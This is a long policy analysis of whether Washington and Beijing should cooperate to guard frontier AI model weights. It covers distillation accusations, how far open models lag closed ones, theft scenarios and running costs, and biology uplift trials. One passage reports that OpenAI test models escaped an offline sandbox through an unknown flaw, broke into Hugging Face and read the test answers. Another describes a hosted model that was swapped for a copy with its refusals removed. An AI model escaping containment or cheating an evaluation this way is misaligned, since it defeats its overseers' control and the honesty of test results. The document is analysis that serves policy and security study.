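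Other sceptics fear that the trailing country will use talks to narrow the leader's lead by seeking relief from whatever is holding it back. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers write that China's delegates went to the 2024 talks in Geneva wanting to lift export controls, while the Americans came to discuss extreme risks. They want Washington to reject any "chips for safety" bargain. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but warns against signing anything, because formal agreements constrain whichever side honours them. Beijing has the opposite fear. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

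MacCarthy and Schonander respond to both fears by proposing talks without bargaining. Each government would explain how it assesses and reduces a risk, and neither would adopt a measure in exchange for a promise from the other. Neither could then use the talks to demand concessions, but a government with badly guarded labs could also take part without improving their security.

Another difficulty is that armies and spy agencies want some of the same AI abilities that would be dangerous in the hands of hostile groups. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, lists several, such as finding unknown software flaws, persuading people to become informants and disrupting an enemy's AI systems. He doubts that either the U.S. or the Chinese government would give them up.

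Rival governments can agree to guard model weights and still use the models for hacking, just as nuclear powers can keep their bombs and still agree that terrorists should have none. A government that plans to use a model for hacking has even more reason to keep criminals from getting it. Secrecy is the harder problem. To decide which models need the strongest protection, officials from both countries would have to compare notes on what those models can do in an attack, which is what a military would most like to hide.

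### The distillation dispute

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024 from American models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The agencies also wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

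Just Security traces these accusations to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar complaints in early 2026, and a White House memo followed in April.

China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered the charge in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a statement translated by Georgetown University's CSET (2026), the ministry said the accusations lacked any actual evidence. It pointed to the short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also cited large American multinationals that describe distillation as widely used. The ministry was thus both denying the practice and treating it as normal. The American agencies partly supported the second position,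 recognising distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They objected to its scale and to the extraction of restricted abilities.

The dispute damages trust on both sides. A Chinese promise to guard weights would depend on companies such as these six and on a government willing to restrain them. If Beijing knew about the distillation and let it continue, as the agencies think likely, American officials have reason to doubt that it would enforce other rules that burden its companies. Chinese officials hear accusations of theft together with threats of sanctions, and may suspect that any talk of protecting models is a cover for holding China back.

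But distillation and weight theft need different defences. A company stops distillers by watching its customers' accounts for suspicious patterns of use. Helping a lab secure its weights would make distillation neither easier nor harder. The dispute has also not stopped the two governments from talking. In its July statement, the ministry asked Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI, and in the same month as the agencies' accusations, the presidents agreed on a direct channel for warnings. A warning channel requires far less trust, though, than letting a rival's experts advise on a lab's security.

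The two problems may become harder to separate if American companies get better at blocking distillation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in the April memo that models built by distillation may lose ground as detection improves, according to Axios. Chinese developers who can no longer learn from a model's answers would have more to gain from a copy of the model itself.

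## The case that theft is the wrong thing to worry about

The arguments for and against cooperation both assume that terrorists and criminals would have to steal a dangerous model. On the diffusion view, they can wait a few months and download one. Stealing weights takes hacking skill or an accomplice, and the thief may be detected. Downloading them is legal and gives the user as much control over the model as a thief would have. If so, a pact between Washington and Beijing against weight theft would leave other routes to a dangerous model open, and its value would depend first on how long terrorists and criminals had to wait for a model they could download.

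### How far behind the free models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as the open one, and counting the time between their releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December with a general index of ability. The leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a Claude model released 64 days before Kimi's weights. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. The lag grows every day until the next strong open release, which is one reason estimates differ.

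Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its own general index to put the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months for hacking. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on only a few simulated networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3.

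The American institute CAISI found a longer lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April across five fields, including mathematics and hacking. It used a method from exam marking, in which a model of ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ. Fitting this formula to the results gives each model a rating, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro rated 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the formula gives DeepSeek's model a 7 percent chance.

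The same model looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI included some tests that are not public, and those favoured the American models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a test they have seen, so the private figures are probably a better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar task.

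The last column of the table applies each estimate to a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model on 1 January.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | When the ability becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December | March or April |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months | May |
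| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | May to August |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | July or August |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | September |

### What the lag does to the value of a lock

If downloadable models lag the frontier by L months, stealing a frontier model gives a gang an advantage for at most L months. For example, if the lag is four months and a gang steals a January model on 1 March, its advantage lasts two months, because from May anyone can download an equally capable model.

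This changes the calculation for countries A and B, where better security at B's labs cost 5 units a year and saved the two countries a combined 7.84. If the 100 units of harm a theft does to each country would build up evenly over two years, and an equally capable free model comes out after four months, the theft causes only the first four months of harm, or about 17 units. The security work then saves the two countries 1.31 units but still costs 5. With a lag of eight months, it saves 2.61. On these assumptions, the lag would have to be a little over 15 months for the savings to cover the cost, and none of the estimates in the table comes close to that.

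But the example follows only one ability. By May the closed models will have gained new abilities, so a gang that can steal repeatedly will stay about L months ahead of people who only download open models.

### A model with its refusals removed

The sums also depend on a downloaded model being as useful to a criminal as a stolen one, which would be wrong if removing its refusals damaged it. An incident at Prime Intellect, which sells access to open models running on its servers, suggests that removing refusals need not damage a model. On 19 November 2026, the company disclosed that an intruder had replaced the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model behind its service with a modified copy (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*). The copy answered customers from 8 to 10 November.

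Prime Intellect then compared the copy with the original on three sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The original refused 600 of the 653 prompts, and the copy refused three. The two models scored identically on a test of advanced science and a test of using software tools, so a customer who checked only the model's abilities would not have noticed the change. Neither test measures skill at hacking or making weapons.

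The intruder did not need to steal a model, because the copy was made from weights that anyone can download. The break-in gave the intruder control over which model other people's software used. Prime Intellect found no evidence that customers' prompts or answers had left its servers. It has not disclosed how the intruder got in or how many requests the copy answered, so outsiders cannot tell whether the swap led to any harm.

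### Rules on what developers may publish

Some people who accept the diffusion view conclude that the two powers should negotiate about open release. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper made this case in The Wire China in June 2026. They propose a working group of American and Chinese experts that would first exchange concerns and good practice, and later write shared standards for high-risk open models. They argue that both governments want open models to flourish, and that a disaster caused by an open model would bring a public backlash in both countries.

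Their main argument is that such rules would be easy to check. Anyone can download an open model and test it against a standard, whereas checking how well a lab guards its weights would mean letting a rival's inspectors in. But once the weights are published for outsiders to test, criminals can copy them too. To prevent harm, the testing has to happen before release, when the rival has no more access to the model than to a closed one. Openness helps more with a simpler rule, a ban on publishing models above some level of danger, because the rival would at least know if the ban had been broken.

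Loke and Casper also warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls, and American officials worry about losing ground to those models. Beijing might see a ban on publication as the kind of technology denial that Zheng Lefeng warned against.

American policy has so far dealt mostly with American companies that use Chinese models. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). It had not done so by October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November officials were discussing a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to state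 on their websites that they use Chinese AI (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Such a rule might win customers for American developers, but it would not stop a criminal gang from using the models.

### Defences instead of rules

Others conclude the opposite, that if dangerous abilities will spread anyway, governments should leave models open and focus on defence. Their best example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

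OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of which it did not plan to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off their safety filters and put them in a computing environment without internet access. According to ORF Middle East, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, broke into Hugging Face, where the test's questions came from, and read the answers. Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

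Hugging Face's staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, but the companies' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of working attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the passwords and keys in the log never left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

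Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that most countries should build their cyber defences on open models. The American companies keep their strongest hacking models for approved customers. Anthropic's programme covers roughly 150 organisations, and Yadav points out that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta cannot join. Nobody can predict who will be attacked next, so a list of approved defenders will always leave some victims out.

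The break-in is good evidence that defenders need a model that will read attack code, but weaker evidence that the model must be open to everyone. A company could lift its filters for customers whose identity it has checked, and OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its own restricted programme. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed models carried out the attack, so the case does not show that open ones had become as dangerous. A gang can also run GLM-5.2 on its own machines as easily as Hugging Face did.

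### Why a short lead may still be worth guarding

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them. A theft in those months would arm attackers before the repairs were finished, so the harm would probably be greatest early on, rather than even as the earlier sums assumed. If three quarters of it fell in the first four months, better security at B's labs would save the two countries 5.88 units, more than its cost of 5. The spending is worthwhile if at least 64 percent of the harm would come before free models catch up. That seems plausible for attacks on software, since a repaired flaw stops being dangerous. It is less plausible for biological weapons, if models can help much with those, because a new vaccine could take longer than the lag.

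Preparation is harder than it sounds, though, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the hole is. Defenders gain only if users install updates quickly. In an October test listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

A thief's lead may also be longer than the lag between closed and open models. All these estimates count from the day a closed model became available to customers, and as Raschka notes, companies may have had equally strong private models before then. If a company keeps a model in-house for three months and open models match it four months after release, someone who stole it at the start of those three months would have a seven-month lead. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased.

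The gap is also widest in the hardest kinds of attack. In July, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) compared models on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test. The best closed models built an attack that could run any code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, though that network had no active defenders. The security company Irregular, which also tested Kimi K3, concluded that open models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack knowledge. If that explains the gap, a thief with a closed model could carry out attacks that someone using a downloaded open model could only attempt, and a lag measured on average scores would understate the advantage gained by theft.

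Finally, the lag depends partly on what developers choose to publish, which governments can influence. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their test results on 23 July, so a government would have had time to test the model and delay its publication. Alibaba publishes some of its models and, according to Epoch AI's data, offers others such as Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. A ban on publishing weights would also have to cover American developers, since Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. It could not undo earlier releases, but it would lengthen the lag for later models. If the lag grew past 15 months, better security at B's labs would be worth the expense even if the harm from a theft built up evenly. Limits on publication would therefore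 make a pact against theft more valuable.

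## Could criminals or terrorists steal a frontier model, run it and cause great harm?

Limits on publishing weights would make theft more attractive to a gang. That matters only if the gang could steal a model, run it and do harm that it could not do with a free one. The evidence on these steps is uneven. Whether a gang could run a stolen model depends mostly on the cost, which can be calculated. Outsiders largely have to trust the companies about how well they guard their weights, and biologists still disagree about how much an AI model helps an amateur with laboratory work.

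### Who has the resources to break in

Much of the discussion of thieves relies on a ranking that RAND published in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways someone might get at a model's weights, from bribery to an armed break-in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the five categories unchanged in their 2026 study of research secrets.

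| Category | People and time | Budget up to | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Many professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Leading criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders |
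| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Criminals and terrorists reach OC3 at most. RAND puts only well-resourced terrorist organisations there, so a small cell with no hackers of its own probably belongs lower. RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled engineer has far less money than a gang and may know little about hacking, but can already get into the building and the computer systems.

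Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop attackers in that category. SL2 is roughly good industry practice applied without gaps, and RAND warned that it does not cover insiders. SL3 is meant to stop gangs and terrorists. It requires a company to give very few people access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. Staff monitor sensitive activity constantly, and the company plans on the assumption that an attacker already has some unexpected way in. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by the most determined states.

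The risk to a company also depends on how many groups are trying. RAND's experts scored the chances of a single operation, and the researchers noted that many attempts make at least one success more likely. In an invented example, if twenty groups each had an independent 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

The ranking is also becoming outdated, because it measures attackers mainly in people, and ten people with a 2026 model can do more than ten people could in 2024. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, made a similar point in Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), saying that AI makes attacks much easier for people with some technical background who used to get stuck. Defenders can use the same models, so the net effect on a well-run company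 is hard to predict.

### What the companies say they can stop

When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it said they should stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and most insiders. They were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state programmes, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. This protection is close to SL3, except that it does not cover the most dangerous insiders.

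In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assessed how hard it would be for companies to reach the matching levels for protecting research know-how, which build on the levels for weights. They thought that most frontier developers might already meet the two lowest levels, and that an ordinary company could probably reach the third. The top two would change how researchers work and travel, and companies might need government help to reach them. If weights are similar, an AI company can probably defend itself against criminals and terrorists without outside help, including from a rival government, though someone still has to make sure that every company does so.

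A newer worry is that AI systems now work inside these companies with some of the access an employee has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security in an appendix on how the company monitors and restricts its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report growing concern among the companies' security staff that an internal AI tool could reveal secrets to unauthorized people.

Outsiders have little evidence to test the companies' claims. In one known lapse, Anthropic left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how Fortune first learned that the model existed, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes. Weights should get much closer protection than product announcements, so the mistake proves little about the chance of a theft, but it suggests that a company can take a danger seriously and still be careless with less sensitive material.

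### Outsiders inside Mythos

One member of the group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The group located the model with information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI-training start-up. It reportedly still had access two weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

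This was access, not theft of the model's weights. According to The Next Web, the company said it found no effect on its core systems and no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

Lindner was more pessimistic and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too, but he offered no evidence of a Chinese breach. More plausibly, he thought that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 companies that Anthropic had given access to the model. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers and still lose control of who uses the model, because every partner has its own contractors.

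No criminal or terrorist group is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The leaks that RAND counted seem not to have required a break-in, because the companies had already shared copies. In 2023 somebody posted the files of Meta's model online while the company was sharing it with approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed the company's 2024 leak on an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer.

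The lack of publicly reported thefts is better evidence about gangs and lone hackers than about spies. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a spy agency with a stolen model would have strong reason to stay quiet. A gang that wanted a ransom would have to tell the victim, and a lone hacker who posted the file online would make the theft public. However, a gang that wanted only to use the model might stay quiet too.

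### What it takes to run a stolen model

A model with 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 2 terabytes. A gang could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 4.4 hours, so the theft could finish overnight, though an alert company would have time to notice it. RAND's SL4 therefore includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. If the limit were 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take 18.5 days.

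To answer at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the fast memory of specialised chips. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes, so 2,000 gigabytes of weights need at least 25 chips. The chips also have to hold the text they are processing, and cloud companies usually rent them in servers of eight, so a more realistic minimum is four servers, with 32 chips and 2,560 gigabytes.

At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the four servers would cost $96 an hour, or about $69,000 for a month of continuous use. That is 7 percent of the $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 operation. Buying the chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $960,000, nearly the whole budget, before any spending on buildings and electricity. The gang could also compress the weights to four and a half bits each, the figure for Kimi K3. The file would then shrink to 1.125 terabytes and fit on 15 chips, so two servers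 would be enough, at about $35,000 a month.

Most organised groups could afford these costs. An established ransomware gang could cover a month's rent with one successful extortion, and even a lone individual could pay for a few hours. RAND puts the price of running a model lower still, at under $7 for a million words, but a gang that rents whole servers also pays for the hours when they sit idle. For a terrorist group, finding an engineer might be harder than finding the money. Free software exists for running large open models, but the engineer would have to adapt it to a model whose design had never been published. The group would also need chips, and a cloud company that checks its customers carefully could refuse to rent to it.

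A thief might also get something better than the public can buy. Anthropic sells Claude Fable to anyone and reserves Claude Mythos for approved organisations, but its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable differs in its strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, which would not stop a thief who had the weights.

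### Amateurs at the laboratory bench

A contagious germ could let a small group kill far more people than it otherwise could, so most trials of how much AI would help terrorists have dealt with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked.

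The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the people with AI succeeded at keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped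 them most.

The trial was too small to rule out a serious effect on finishing the work. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of people without AI to complete the core tasks and 40.4 percent of those with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. A terrorist group would also have had to find its own laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues provided, but it could have spent longer than the eight weeks the trial allowed.

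*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) cast doubt on whether the low success rate showed that practical skill matters more than good advice. The analysis, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. In the original count, 56 people with AI had asked for the right pieces and 12 had succeeded, a rate of 21 percent. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent.

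AI had given much of the bad advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. But the 41 percent may overstate how well the other participants would have done with the right pieces, because the people who chose those pieces may also have been better in the laboratory.

AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology problems solved on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices such problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a likely range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better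 alone than the novices did with their help.

In the same trial, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If a company's own service gives dangerous answers that easily, a would-be terrorist does not need to steal the model. The trial was in 2025, however, and Anthropic has since expanded its biological safeguards. Stronger safeguards on the public service make a stolen copy more valuable, for much the same reason that limits on publishing weights do.

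*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the human trials since 2023, most of them small. One with 15 teams found no significant uplift from AI in 2024, and a laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of any in 2025. In another 2025 trial, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's results by 2.53, and help from Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, by 1.7. The findings may differ partly because the trials measured different skills, such as answering questions, writing a plan or growing a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against comparing the figures directly for that reason.

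Newer models have reduced the errors in people's virology plans but have not yet made the plans work. Anthropic ran a virology trial before it offered Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026. People using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's report. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In November the AI developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3 by having novices plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave novices material help. However, the group was small and included one extreme result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

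The AI companies' own judgements sound more alarming than these trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model in the CB-1 category, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not in CB-2, for help with new ones. According to MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the same decision for Mythos 5.1, CB-1 means that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. This judgement is easier to reconcile with the trials if the category is a precaution. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that the models gave such help. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more trials with human participants.

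The public laboratory trials have also mostly tested beginners, who may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a lone attacker who gains information still lacks skill and equipment, whereas an organised group can pool its members' skills and put the same information to practical use. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed in its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons before it turned to sarin. An AI model that could spot the mistakes of a group like that might do more harm than one that teaches a thousand beginners basic laboratory skills.

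Real cases of misuse also support this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, and the users were scientists, as Gounder (2026), an American doctor, explains in *Anthropic report*. The company saw what they were doing and blocked it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) finds that AI can write laboratory instructions for biology experiments and help troubleshoot them, but that its effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain because of practical barriers, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated people to its advisory panel.

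Scientists at SecureBio are less reassured by those barriers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They had predicted that 27 percent of the people with AI in the original trial would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did, which is a reason to treat their other estimates with care.

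The evidence up to late 2026 does not show that a stolen model would turn an amateur into a successful bioterrorist. It also does not establish what a trained person could do with one, and the older results are unsafe to rely on because the models' advice has improved since 2025.

### Gangs with a hacking model

Hacking requires no laboratory, so help from AI should lead to harm more directly than it does in biology. Controlled trials with human beginners are scarcer for hacking than for biology. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes one novice who used AI in hacking contests, and reports signs that it gave the novice a sense of direction and sped up the work. One learner solving contest puzzles is weak evidence about gangs attacking defended networks.

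Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to threaten to release it. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic could close the criminal's accounts, but the same criminal running a stolen copy could have continued until the police found the servers.

The newest models are far stronger than the ones in that case. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A thief who ran the same search would have had a list of flaws to attack. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its public version, it called them its strongest hacking models to date. It later reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test it published. It also saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities,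 but a gang would not need them, because many organisations leave known flaws unfixed for months.

A February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was automating more parts of attacks but that fully autonomous attacks remained limited. Without people, AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", according to the report as quoted by TechInformed. The systems lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. That judgement was out of date five months later, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

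Stealing a frontier model would therefore seem to help hackers more than people seeking biological weapons, at least for a few months, because free models lag furthest behind in the hardest hacking attacks. Whether a gang with a stolen model could do great harm, beyond ordinary crime, depends on the target. An extortionist needs victims who can still pay, so the worst attacks are more likely to come from someone who wants destruction or loses control of the attack. Two attacks in 2017 came close to causing great harm, and both used tools that a government had lost.

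### When a government loses its copy

The best state hackers may be able to copy a model that no criminal gang could steal. The copy's security then depends on an intelligence agency and its contractors. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the best-known example. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools it had obtained from the agency. Nobody has publicly established who the group was. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, a tool that let an attacker take over Windows computers across a network. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

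In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. In June the NotPetya attack used the same tool and others to wipe computers, first in Ukraine and then at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion.

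The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, rather than terrorists or independent gangs. Criminals also used EternalBlue, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but that did far less damage. The episode shows that a powerful government can lose dangerous software and that others will quickly use it. It is weaker evidence that non-state groups would cause the worst harm.

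A stolen model would spread less easily than EternalBlue, a small piece of code that runs on an ordinary computer, because using the model would require a large download and rented chips. Its danger might last longer, though. EternalBlue no longer worked against a network once it had Microsoft's fix, but a stolen model could still be used to find new flaws until defenders had something as good. The time free models take to catch up also limits that period.

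The route through a government also changes the earlier calculation for countries A and B. Suppose A guards its labs well, with a 2 percent yearly risk of theft by criminals or terrorists, and B has no frontier model of its own. B's spies then copy A's best model, and B guards the copy badly, with a 6 percent yearly risk that it leaks to such a group. The yearly chance that such a group gets the model by at least one route is 7.88 percent, the same as when B had a badly guarded model of its own.

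If B had stolen the model from A, A would gain just as much as before from better security in B. But B would have to admit the theft before A could offer to help guard the copy, and A would be helping to protect its own stolen property.

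## What the United States and Russia did about loose nuclear weapons after 1991

From 1992, the United States paid for fences, railway cars and storage vaults to secure the former Soviet nuclear arsenal. Some of the record supports the view that rivals cooperate because they fear a shared threat. For example, Russian generals asked the Pentagon to help them move warheads by rail. But the work began when Russia could not pay its own bomb designers, and most of it stopped once Russia had money again, so Russia's poverty might explain the cooperation as well as fear does.

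### How the fear became a law

In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to seize power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They failed within days, but the Soviet republics then began to break away, and several had nuclear weapons on their soil. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a CIA list from that September showing 3,429 strategic (long-range) warheads outside Russia. Most were in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and the rest were in Belarus.

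In November 1991 Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became defence secretary, briefed about 20 senators over breakfast. According to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the Pentagon's official history of the programme that followed, he told them that the Soviet Union had some 27,000 nuclear weapons, and that the danger extended to the laboratories, the closed cities where the scientists lived and the trains that carried warheads to their depots. He said that if the country broke up, only Russia would have the means to look after all this. He recommended that the United States pay for help with moving, dismantling and storing the weapons.

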